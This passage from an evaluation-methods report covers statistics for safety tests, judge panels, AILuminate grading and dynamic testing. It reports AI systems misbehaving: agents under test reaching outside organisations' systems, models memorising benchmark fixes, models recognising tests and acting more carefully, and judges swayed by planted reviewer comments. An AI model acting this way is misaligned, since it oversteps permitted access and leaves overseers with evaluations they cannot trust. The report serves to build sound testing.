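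The benchmarks were also poorly documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information needed to fill in the cards. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 had scores that differed by more than the cards' 5% threshold. That threshold ignores sampling error, so some of these differences may be chance. The share of missing settings may also be too high, because a program that copies a leaderboard can miss settings published elsewhere.

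### What a common format cannot fix

A complete record can show that two tests used different system prompts, but the body would need a new run to find out what either model would have scored with the other prompt. The record also may not explain why results differ. Every Eval Ever's format revealed Pythia's empty answers, but Batzner and colleagues had to search HELM's files and code for the cause.

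Saved responses partly solve the problem of comparing results, because researchers can rescore them with a common rule. Masters and colleagues did this and found that changing only the scoring rule moved results by up to 20.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one test of tool use. Researchers can also check saved records for missed harm, such as the forbidden tool calls that came with 20.6% of the responses that had passed as safe in GAP, a test of tool safety.

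A shared interface could make it easier to apply the same checks to agents with different scaffolds. In *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) propose one that exposes an agent's answer, its tool calls and information for auditors. They describe it as unfinished and still in need of testing.

### The margin of error

Even with identical settings, a test on a limited number of prompts gives only an estimate. Suppose 10 of 100 independent attack prompts succeed. The approximate 95% margin of error is:

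1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.059

This is 5.9 percentage points, so the plausible range runs from about 4% to 16%. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. The formula doesn't work for very low rates. With no successes, it would give a margin of zero.

A comparison of two models is even less certain. If a second model has a rate of 15% on another 100 prompts, the margin of error for the difference is about 9 points, so the 5-point gap could easily be chance. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing their results prompt by prompt usually reduces the uncertainty.

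Repeated samples of one prompt are not independent, because some prompts are consistently more effective than others. If the body runs each of the 100 prompts five times, applying the formula to all 500 responses would give a margin of 2.6 points. But if each prompt either always succeeds or always fails, the repeats add no information about how other prompts would do, and the true margin is still 5.9 points.

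Most tests fall between these extremes. The body can calculate an effective sample size by dividing the number of responses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between results for the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, the 500 responses give about as much information as 167 independent ones, and the margin of error is 4.6 points.

Two runs are enough for a rough estimate of ρ. At a success rate of 10%, unrelated results would agree on about 82% of prompts, since both runs would succeed on 1% and fail on 81%. If the runs agree on every prompt, ρ is 1, and if they agree on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, ρ is 0.5. An easier method is to calculate one success rate for each prompt and treat those 100 rates as the data. Ten jailbreak versions of the same harmful request also belong in one group, since they are likely to succeed or fail for similar reasons.

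Results for categories with few tests need particular care. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 agent tests three times, and the number of successful attacks stayed the same across all three runs in 16 of 30 risk categories. The categories averaged two tests each, and with two tests, one changed result can move a category's attack success rate by 50 percentage points.

These margins reflect only the limited number of prompts and runs. They don't include errors by the judge, which more prompts won't remove.

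### Isolating agents during tests

An agent with tools can do real damage during a test. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI described one case in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

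Telling an agent to stay inside the test environment is therefore not enough. Controls outside the agent have to block access to everything it doesn't need. If the body later tests an assistant that submits applications, it should use a separate machine without an internet connection, set up with imitation versions of the benefit systems, invented residents and passwords that work nowhere else. Keeping the machine offline is easier with an open-weight model, which can run inside the same closed network.

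Before the first run, staff should try to reach an outside address from the test machine and confirm that they can't. They also need limits on run time and number of actions, a way to stop the test from outside the machine, and an alert when a connection is blocked. Restoring the machine to the same state after each run prevents one agent's leftover files from affecting the next result.

### A minimum record for each run

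The basic settings that Evaluation Cards check for an ordinary test are only temperature and maximum length. Repeating a safety test takes much more. The body should keep:

- the test's name and version, the hash of its file, the items selected and any random seed
- the model's exact version, the hash of its weights, the quantisation method, and the software and hardware that ran it
- the full system prompt, prompt template and chat template
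- the temperature and other sampling settings, maximum length, stop signals and number of attempts per item
- the filters in use, with their versions and thresholds
- for agents, the scaffold, tools, limits and isolation
- the scoring rule, or the judge's version, settings and full instructions
- the harness and other software versions, the date and who ran the test
- the number of passes, failures, errors and skipped items, with the margin of error and how the body calculated it
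- every response and verdict, listed by item number

The body doesn't have to publish all of this. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) comes with its code and every verdict, listed by prompt number, but not the models' replies to harmful prompts. The body could show such replies only to an auditor.

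## Scoring with several judges and several tests

Running more prompts narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct a judge's mistakes. Adding judges or tests can reduce those mistakes, though usually by less than people expect.

### How a single judge goes wrong

Almost every jailbreak paper uses an automated judge to measure the attack success rate it reports, as Gao notes in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026). The simplest judges look for keywords. If a test forbids revealing an employee's name, a keyword rule may count the refusal "I can't give you Ana Silva's address" as a leak. Checking answers against a list of refusal phrases misclassifies them in a similar way.

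A language model is a more flexible judge but has its own biases. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) mention in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* that some judges prefer an answer because of its position in a comparison, and that some put style ahead of substance. A judge that favors style might pass a dangerous answer because it sounds calm and professional.

Judges are also weaker in some languages. *AILuminate* describes automatic evaluators' poor coverage of many African languages as a known problem. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), so there is little material for checking judges in other languages.

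Finally, a judge may correctly apply a policy that doesn't suit the service, so the body needs a judge that applies the body's own policy. Under MLCommons' rules for financial, medical, legal and electoral advice, an answer passes if it carries a disclaimer, even if it is wrong. An assistant could pass by quoting last year's income limit with a disclaimer and fail by quoting this year's limit without one.

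### Checking a judge against human labels

The body measures a judge's errors by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of the assistant's answers. For each language, it needs the miss rate (the share of harmful answers that the judge passes, or 100% minus recall) and the false-positive rate. A random sample may contain very few harmful answers, so the body should add some from its jailbreak tests.

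Suppose the sample contains 100 harmful and 200 harmless answers. The judge misses 12 of the harmful ones and flags 10 of the harmless ones, so its miss rate is 12% and its false-positive rate is 5%. In the full test, it flags 9% of answers. The body can then estimate the true share of harmful answers:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

= (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.88 − 0.05) = 0.048

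Only about 4.8% of the answers are harmful, and slightly more than half of the flags are false. The 4.8% estimate is uncertain because the false-positive rate, measured on 200 harmless answers, has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the real rate were 2%, about 8% of the answers would be harmful, and if it were 8%, about 1% would be. Extra labels on harmless answers are therefore especially useful when harm is rare.

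Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that benchmarks often reduce disagreement between human annotators to a single label. The body should count the judge's errors separately for answers on which all annotators agreed, because those errors are the clearest.

Goel and colleagues compared five candidate judges on a small set of answers with known labels, after applying jailbreak techniques to the prompts. The table's last column shows the share of answers each judge would label harmful if 10% truly were.

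| Candidate | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Share it would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 29.7% | 35% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 77% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 18% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 23% |

The researchers chose candidate 1 as the best balance, but its error rates don't apply to every kind of test. When they sent ordinary harmful requests to 39 models, this judge flagged 20.1% of the answers on average, so its false-positive rate on those answers must have been well below 29.7%. The body should measure a judge on answers like those the judge will score.

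Goel and colleagues also suggest paraphrasing or restyling answers to see whether the judge's verdict changes. They recommend keeping a small, rotating set of difficult cases, such as negations and borderline violations. The body could rerun that set whenever it updates the judge.

### Three kinds of ensemble

"Ensemble" can refer to three different procedures:

- A judge panel gives one response to several judges and combines their verdicts. It can correct individual scoring errors.
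- A test battery measures one risk with several tests. It makes the result less dependent on one set of questions.
- An overall grade combines results for different risks. It corrects no errors, and whoever designs it has to decide how much each risk counts.

A test battery is useful only if the tests differ more than HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do. Even then, averaging the results can mislead. In the experiment with 39 models, 79.9% of answers to ordinary harmful requests were acceptable, compared with 60.1% when the requests used jailbreak techniques. An average of 70% would describe neither situation, so Goel and colleagues report both figures and the difference between them, which they call the resilience gap. Under attack, 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade.

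Averaging over attacks creates a similar problem. The benchmark weights every technique equally, so ineffective techniques dilute the effect of the strongest ones. A real attacker can use whichever works best. The body should report the result for the most effective technique as well as the average.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose a panel has three judges, each with a miss rate and a false-positive rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong when at least two judges are wrong:

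3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

This is an error rate of 2.8%. Other rules lead to different mistakes.

| Rule | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2.8% | 2.8% | The judges are about equally accurate, and both mistakes matter equally |
| Weighted vote | 2.8% | 2.8% | Human labels show that some judges are more accurate than others |
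| Any flag | 0.1% | 27.1% | The harm is rare and severe, and someone can check the flags |
| Escalation on disagreement | 0.1% | 0.1% | Staff can read the 27% of answers on which the judges disagree |

The weighted vote matches the majority here only because the judges are equally accurate. The figures for escalation assume that staff are always right.

Now suppose the judges err independently, one on 5% of answers and the other two on 20% each. A majority vote is wrong on 5.6%, slightly worse than the best judge alone. The standard weight for an independent judge with error rate e is ln((1 − e)/e), which gives 2.94 to the best judge and 1.39 to each of the others. The best judge then outvotes the other two combined, so the panel's error rate is 5% and the body might as well drop the weaker judges.

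The any-flag rule is common where missing a problem is worse than raising a false alarm. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies it to computer-written database queries, accepting a query only if every judge approves. The any-flag rule is poor for estimating an attack success rate because the false alarms of all the judges add up.

### Shared errors

Judges often make the same mistakes. Suppose all three fail together on 5% of answers, perhaps because they all misunderstand the same slang, and each still errs on 10% overall. On the other 95% of answers, each judge has an error rate of 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3%. If those remaining errors are independent, the majority's error rate is:

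0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) = 0.058

The majority is now wrong on about 5.8% of answers, twice as many as before, although no individual judge has become less accurate. Adding judges hardly helps, because a majority of nine judges with the same shared failure would still be wrong on 5.0%. Three judges with independent errors are therefore more accurate than nine that fail together.

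Escalating split verdicts to staff doesn't solve the problem either. Staff would read about 14% of the answers, but the judges would agree on the wrong verdict for another 5%, which nobody would check. The body should therefore also review a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Those ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The formula for the effective sample size of repeated prompts gives the same result, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less information than five independent ones.

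The most accurate judges shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so using judges from three companies doesn't guarantee three independent opinions. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

The body can use its labelled answers to check whether judges make mistakes on the same answers. If two judges are each wrong on 30 of 300 answers, and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about three. If they are both wrong on 16, their errors overlap about as much as those in the example of shared failure. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a trusted set like this to choose the voting rule before applying it to new data.

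### Panels compared with single judges

Judge panels became popular after Pat Verga and colleagues argued in 2024 that several smaller models could do better than one large judge. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested panels on safety data, using six open-weight models, all at least a generation old, to judge 200 items from each of six datasets.

A single model flagged 36.4% of harmless items on average. A majority vote reduced this to 21.6%, but would have reduced it to 8.6% if the models' errors had been independent. The vote achieved only about half of that improvement because some items were difficult for all the models.

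This improvement is measured against the average model, whereas a deployer would pick the best one it could find. The panel also flagged an item only if at least four of the six models did, so a tie counted as safe. That rule tends to reduce false alarms but increase misses.

Panels compare less favourably with the best single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports similar results for grading answers against written criteria, which is a different task from judging safety. The combined verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge, though the researchers picked that judge using the same data, which favours it. The three-model panel also made the same error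 on 73 of the 84 answers that another kind of model had confidently misjudged.

Hu and Qu also tested what happens when all the judges see the same misleading message, in this case invented comments from six other reviewers. The panel flagged 43.0% of harmless items when those reviewers abstained, and all of them when the reviewers unanimously called the items unsafe. When the comments called harmful items safe, the share that the panel missed rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%, because most models resisted the comments. A claimed senior reviewer was more persuasive for some models, and led Qwen2.5-7B to reverse 99.4% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts.

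The body should therefore keep each judge's vote hidden from the others until all have voted. It could start with the judge that does best on its labelled answers, then add another only if the pair makes fewer errors on labelled answers not used to choose them. Each extra judge costs money that might be better spent on human review.

### How AILuminate scores responses

MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark uses a panel of judges to produce its overall grade. The official test sends 12,000 confidential prompts to a system, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories.

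To build the panel, MLCommons collected responses from several AI systems and hired two companies to label them. Three people rated each response, and the majority rating became its label. MLCommons then used the labels to adapt existing guard models, and wrote judging instructions for general-purpose language models.

It also adjusted the judges' caution based on the entropy of their verdicts, which measures uncertainty. If a judge gives "safe" a probability of 95%, the entropy is 0.20. At 55%, it is 0.69, close to the maximum. Treating uncertain "safe" verdicts as unsafe, for example, reduces misses but creates more false alarms.

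MLCommons prioritized few misses and repeatable results when choosing how to combine the verdicts. It keeps the exact models and the voting rule secret because a developer could otherwise use the panel as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the panel's errors or reusing the panel for their own tests.

The grade depends on the share of responses that violate MLCommons' rules, usually in comparison with a reference system.

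| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference share |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference share |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference share |

MLCommons sets the reference at the worse score of the two safest systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. "Good" therefore means roughly as safe as a leading small open model. One system with that grade can have almost three times the violation rate of another, and a system's grade can fall simply because the reference has improved.

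*AILuminate* acknowledges that the panel has a high false-positive rate and that evaluator error is the largest observed source of uncertainty. A result's possible range can span several grades. The published rates of 17.1% for misses and 29.7% for false positives are for a different evaluator, the single judge in the draft jailbreak benchmark. MLCommons says these rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

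According to *AILuminate*, false alarms have much less effect on grades because they also raise the reference score. But they still bring a system's score closer to the reference score. Suppose the true share of violations is 10% for the reference and 20% for another system. The second system has twice as many violations, so it should be graded "Fair". With the jailbreak judge's error rates, the measured shares would be 35.0% and 40.3%, a ratio of only 1.15, and the system would be graded "Good".

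### One grade for many risks

A total can also hide a severe failure. Suppose a system violates the rules in 0.5% of responses in each of 11 categories and in 12% of responses about suicide and self-harm. With 1,000 prompts per category, that makes 175 violations in 12,000 responses, or 1.5%. If the reference system's rate is 1.5% in every category, the system's overall grade is "Good". But in suicide and self-harm, it has eight times as many violations as the reference and would get a "Poor".

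No neutral formula can prevent this. Some totals in Solanke's catalogue weight every part equally, some weight parts by subject or difficulty, and some put certain requirements ahead of all others. Even equal weighting isn't neutral, because it counts a copied song lyric as heavily as encouragement to commit suicide.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, has a broader objection to general benchmarks. She notes that researchers test a drug's safety for a particular illness, dose and type of patient, rather than for all uses at once.

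Supporters of a single grade can reply that buyers need something simple. MLCommons designed its overall grade for people without technical training who have to decide whether to buy or release a system. A buyer comparing three models across 12 categories in two languages will have 72 results. The officials who approve the purchase are unlikely to study them all, and without an agreed overall grade they may rely on whichever figure the seller advertises.

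This is a good argument for having a total, but not for publishing it alone. AILuminate itself gives a grade for each hazard next to the overall one. An overall grade can help the body decide which models to test, but it can't show whether a model is fit for the body's residents, especially since MLCommons has published results in English and French but not Portuguese.

The body could fit its own results on one page, with the total at the top. Below that, it should give a separate result for each risk in each language, with the number of test items, the margin of error and the judge's error rates. Before testing, the body should set a limit for each serious harm. For example, a model that exceeds the limit for self-harm should fail, whatever its total, until the body has added a safeguard and tested the model again.

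## Keeping tests current with dynamic evaluation

The body's page of results will become less reliable even if the assistant doesn't change. Residents will start asking about new benefits, attackers will find new jailbreaks, and the test questions may leak. Dynamic evaluation replaces or varies the questions, but then a change in the score may come from the test instead of the assistant.

### Why fixed public tests lose value

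Contamination is hard to avoid once a test and its answers are on the web, because developers train language models on huge amounts of web text. A model's score then partly measures what it has memorized. A developer can also train towards a test without copying it, for example by training on thousands of generated requests in the same style. In both cases, the score can rise much more than safety does.

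Tests can also stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest yet reached and so close together that chance could explain the differences. They found that nearly half of 60 text benchmarks were saturated, and that older benchmarks were saturated more often. Benchmarks curated by experts lasted longer. Keeping the questions private made little difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

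Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error (SE) of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means that the test can't separate the top models. Suppose the best model scores 95% on 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 93%. To limit the influence of test size, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if the test had only 20 questions, the square root of 400. The standard error is then 7.5 points and the index is 0.93, in their highest band. With all 400 questions, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the index 0.24, which they call low. Switching between the two calculations hardly changed the order of the 60 benchmarks, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band. The link with age is therefore more reliable than the figure of nearly half, which depends on the bands.

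A saturated safety test can still reveal regressions. If every candidate model refuses 99% of the test's requests, the body can't use it to choose between them, but a later fall to 90% would show that an update had broken something.

New uses can leave a test incomplete, even if its questions are well protected. If the body starts letting residents upload photographs of letters, its existing questions won't test whether the assistant obeys instructions hidden in an image.

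### Exposed problems and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had leaked problems and faulty scoring. Its 500 problems come from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before it was repaired, and writes a change. It passes if the change satisfies automated tests that the model cannot see. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

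OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two further checks. In the first, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation detail, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

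Those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems, so there may be more faults.

For the second check, GPT-5 questioned three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem, for up to 15 turns each, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had access to the repairs and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

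The two faults made each other worse. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a faulty test that rejects other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem didn't state. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, but its checks don't show how many points any model gained from memory.

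New questions need as much review as the old ones did, because replacing leaked questions would not have fixed the scoring. The body could repeat the mistake by writing a marking rule that accepts only "housing allowance" and fails an answer that says "rent support".

### Replacing questions on a schedule

The simplest kind of dynamic evaluation replaces part of the test on fixed dates. The body first writes a specification that sets the topics and their proportions, the languages, and the rules for an acceptable answer. At each renewal, writers produce new questions to that specification and annotators label them. Staff then try the questions on the current assistant to find faulty ones. They should remove only those, since removing questions because the assistant gets them wrong would make the test easier. The body then retires the oldest questions and gives the test a new version number.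 The specification, the scoring rule and the remaining questions stay the same.

0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, adds tests to its scanner's free library as it discloses weaknesses found through its bug bounty programme. The first six tests use techniques that had all worked against AI systems in public use.

The free tests necessarily lag behind the discoveries, so a good result shows that an assistant resists attacks developers have already had time to address. The scoring software is also open, so users can score new attacks by the same rule, but Mozilla was updating that software when it released the scanner. The body should therefore record the versions of both the attacks and the scoring software. It should also report results for new attacks separately, because adding ten strong ones would raise the overall attack success rate even if the assistant had not changed.

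### Generating questions from a written policy

A language model can write test questions much faster than people. The body would give it a description of the assistant and one rule from its policy, then ask for a set number of messages that might lead the assistant to break the rule. People would remove unsuitable messages, the assistant would answer the rest, and a judge would check the answers against the rule. For the next round, the body would generate new messages but keep the same policy, generator instructions and judge.

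*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) used this method to test commercial models with Aymara AI, a tool from Contreras's own company. He wrote ten policies and had the tool generate 25 prompts for each. For some policies, the default prompts weren't good enough, so he added examples of good and bad prompts or more detailed instructions. Each model answered all 250 prompts, and the AI model that had written the prompts marked every answer safe or unsafe.

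A second AI system then looked for prompts that were scored inconsistently. Contreras dropped 24 of them, which left 4,520 answers. One person, who couldn't see the tool's verdicts, labelled 226 of those answers and agreed with the tool on 93%, with a kappa of 0.85. That is good agreement, but Contreras measured it after removing the most ambiguous prompts and with only one human rater.

Average scores ranged from 86.2% safe for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Command R. Scores varied even more between policies, with models averaging 95.7% on misinformation but 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, where Contreras counted satire of public figures as a violation. Some developers allow such satire, so part of the low score reflects a disagreement about policy.

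Contreras found no statistically significant difference between any two models after correcting for the number of comparisons. His analysis used only ten scores per model, one for each policy, and the large differences between policies obscured those between models. In a prompt-by-prompt comparison, a 34-point gap on 226 shared prompts is far outside the margin of error of about 8 points. Gaps as small as the 0.2 points between the top two models are not meaningful.

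He tested only in English and kept most of the prompts private so that developers couldn't train their models on them. The body could copy the method without the company's tool, but it would have to check the generated Portuguese messages itself.

### Conversations that adapt to the answers

An adaptive test can follow up on a model's answers, which a fixed list of questions can't. A person describes a situation, and a second model, called the auditor, plays the user. The auditor chooses each new message based on the last reply, until it succeeds or reaches the turn limit. A judge then scores the whole conversation. The body might describe a resident who gradually reveals that she hasn't reported her partner's income and presses for help in hiding it. The situation, auditor, judge and turn limit stay constant, but every conversation is different.

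Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents a free tool for tests of this kind. Its auditor can also return to an earlier point in a conversation and try another approach. The first version came with 111 situations and a judge that scores 36 qualities, such as deception of the user. Petri is meant for exploring what a model might do, and Anthropic writes that it is "not primarily built to be a benchmark" and that its scores are rarely useful in absolute terms.

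Its judges are also somewhat inconsistent. When one judge scored the same conversations twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 gave several OpenAI models better scores than other judges did. Anthropic uses Petri to assess its own models, so it has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to make the results more credible.

Bloom, a related free tool, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. It works in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). A model works out what the behaviour would look like, writes situations that could bring it out, and plays the user in each one. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. A settings file records the behaviour's description and the models used, and Gupta and colleagues want users to publish it with every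 result.

To validate Bloom, its developers instructed models to behave in ten odd ways and checked whether Bloom could tell them from the same models without those instructions. It could for nine of the behaviours, but not for self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one. The best judge model's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations, though the developers had refined the judging instructions based partly on that model's mistakes.

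The validation results also depended heavily on the auditor. For one odd behaviour, increasing pep, the altered and ordinary models differed by about 6 points with most auditors, but by only 1 with GPT-5. An organisation that changes its auditor between two tests therefore can't compare the results. Bloom can also send every model the same set of single messages, which makes comparison easier but rules out follow-up questions.

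### Hidden questions held by a third party

Another organisation, such as a university, can write test questions for the body and keep them secret from it. The body sends the university the model file, system prompt and filters. The university runs the test on its own computers and returns the scores for each category with their margins of error. If a provider hosted the model, the questions would have to pass through the provider's servers, where the provider could keep them.

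The university should also limit the number of attempts. If the body submitted 30 versions of the assistant and kept the one with the best score, it would be fitting the assistant to the test even without seeing any of the questions.

A private test keeps the same questions, so scores from different years are directly comparable. But the questions become too easy over time even when they're secret, which may be why private benchmarks did no better than public ones in the study by Akhtar and colleagues. Outsiders also can't inspect a private test, which raises the separate question of whether they should trust it.

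### When the score changes along with the questions

The main objection to dynamic evaluation is that a lower score may mean only that the new questions are harder. Suppose the assistant scores 90% on the first version of the test and 84% on the second. The body also runs a reference model, an exact copy of an earlier model, and its score falls from 88% to 83%. The reference model hasn't changed, so its 5-point fall must come from the test or from chance. That leaves about 1 point of the assistant's 6-point fall to explain. With 400 questions in each version, the margin of error on that 1 point could be almost 7 points, so there is no evidence that the assistant has become worse.

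The subtraction works only if the new questions are harder by about the same amount for both models. They would not be if the assistant's model had learned the old questions in training, because its first score would have been too high. Its score would then drop further than the reference model's even if its behaviour had not changed. A much larger drop is therefore a reason to check for contamination before attributing the drop to an update.

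Old models are easier to rerun if their weights are open, because the body can keep the file indefinitely, whereas the provider of a hosted model may withdraw it. The reference model also needs this year's benefit rules along with the new questions, or it will fail for lack of information and make the test look harder than it is.

Anchor items, which are questions that stay the same from one version to the next, provide a second check. If the assistant does as well as before on the anchors but worse on the new questions, the new ones are probably harder. If it improves only on the anchors, somebody may have trained or adjusted it on them. The anchors should cover every topic and stay private.

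Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, offer a more precise version, which they apply to refusals and over-refusals among other things. It uses a formula from educational testing called the Rasch model, in which θ is a model's ability and β is the difficulty of a question:

probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model with an ability of 2 passes a question of difficulty 2 half the time and one of difficulty 0 about 88% of the time. Nine reference models answer each question 40 times to set its difficulty. To test a new model, the researchers keep those difficulties and estimate only the model's ability. If the existing questions are too easy or too hard for it, they search for new ones that it passes about half the time. The nine reference models answer those too, which puts old and new questions on the same scale.

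The method needs 360 answers per question to set the difficulty, and the same nine models must remain available. It also assumes that a question is equally hard for all models of the same ability, an assumption that contamination would again undermine. The body could more realistically use one or two reference models and a set of anchors.

Anchors may not work across languages, because a question can be harder in Portuguese than in English for reasons unrelated to the model's general ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) chooses as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages, then uses them to look for shifts in the rest. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tests its own method for choosing anchors on simulated data. In that simulation, the method does worst when all the unstable prompts become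 harder or easier together, because the errors then don't cancel out. The body can avoid the problem by keeping separate anchors for each language and comparing Portuguese results only with earlier Portuguese results.

Version numbers matter even when an update only adds questions. Petri's second version added 70 situations to the original 111. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that absolute scores depend on the proportion of situations that could bring out a given behaviour, which it calls largely arbitrary. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable unless someone runs the same model on both.

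### Models that recognise tests

Some capable models can tell when they are being tested and behave more carefully, which makes them look safer than they are. Tests written by models contain plenty of clues. In messages written by Petri's auditor, the word "curious" appeared 233 times as often as in real human chats, and each message contained 5.8 times as many questions.

For the second version, Anthropic rewrote the situations and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor before the tested model sees them. With both changes, signs that Claude models had recognised the test fell by a median of 47.3%. The developers mainly worked on cases where a model said in its reasoning that it was in a test, which are easier to catch than cases where it recognises the test silently.

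To make the tests more realistic, the developers hid opportunities for bad behaviour among ordinary material, and some models missed them. As a result, those models took fewer unrequested actions, which could be mistaken for better behaviour.

Real material makes audits more realistic than better wording does. Anthropic reports that giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised a measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests for cheating on coding tasks. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes using a specially trained model to write more natural messages. The individual messages became more realistic, but the whole conversations did not, because the harmful situations and the unnatural course of the conversations still showed that they were tests.

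The body can therefore make its tests more realistic by using the assistant's actual system prompt, filters and benefit documents. Its ordinary questions about rent probably give few clues that they are tests, especially if people wrote them. A staged conversation about hiding income is easier to recognise as a test, so the body should treat a good result there as weaker evidence.

Tests written by a model also reflect that model's blind spots. Anthropic found that current models are poor at inventing realistic situations but good at producing variations on a person's idea. When Gupta and colleagues asked different models for political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more that leaned towards the Democrats. Staff who answer residents' calls should supply the situations, and a model can then write variations on them.

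### A renewal schedule for the assistant

The body's held-out test has 600 messages, of which 400 are ordinary questions and 200 need a refusal or special care. The body can set aside 150 of these messages as anchors, keeping the same proportions and dividing them between the two languages.

| When | What the body does | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Runs a short set of known problems, adds rewritten versions of the worst conversations from that month's review, and tries any new attacks from the scanner | Earlier problems and the scoring rule |
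| Every six months | Replaces 150 of the held-out messages, then runs the assistant and the reference model on the old and new versions | The other 450 messages, including the anchors, and the specification |
| Before changing the model, a filter or the system prompt | Runs the full held-out test on the assistant with and without the change | The test and every other component |
| When benefit rules change | Corrects the expected answers and gives the new rules to the assistant and the reference model | The wording of questions that still make sense |
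| Once a year | Runs adaptive conversations, has a partner run its hidden questions, and reviews the policy | The situations, auditor and judge, and the partner's questions |

The monthly problems should stay out of the held-out test. They were chosen because the assistant failed on them, so including them would make its ordinary performance look worse than it is.

The anchors can show only large changes. At a score of 90%, the margin of error is about 5 points for all 150 messages and nearly 7 for the 75 in each language. After two years, the body should start replacing the anchors too, a few at each renewal, so that old and new ones overlap for at least one version.

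## What evaluation costs and how to reduce it

Under the renewal schedule, the public-service body has to do several full test runs a year. The harnesses and most of the datasets have no licence fee, but the body still has to pay for computing, tools and people's time.

### The cost formula

The first thing to work out is the number of responses:

responses = benchmarks × prompts per benchmark × languages × samples per prompt

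The cost of testing one model is then:

cost = responses × (generation + judging + tools) + hours of labelling and engineering × hourly wage

Generation is the computing needed to write one response, and judging covers all the judges' verdicts on that response. Tools include paid searches and the isolated machines that agents work on. Repeated runs count as extra samples, so they multiply everything in the brackets.

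If the body runs six benchmarks of 1,000 prompts each, in two languages, with five samples per prompt, it collects 60,000 responses. The table uses an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens and a wage of $30 an hour.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 60,000 responses × 500 tokens | $30 |
| Three judges | 60,000 responses × 3 judges × 1,000 tokens | $180 |
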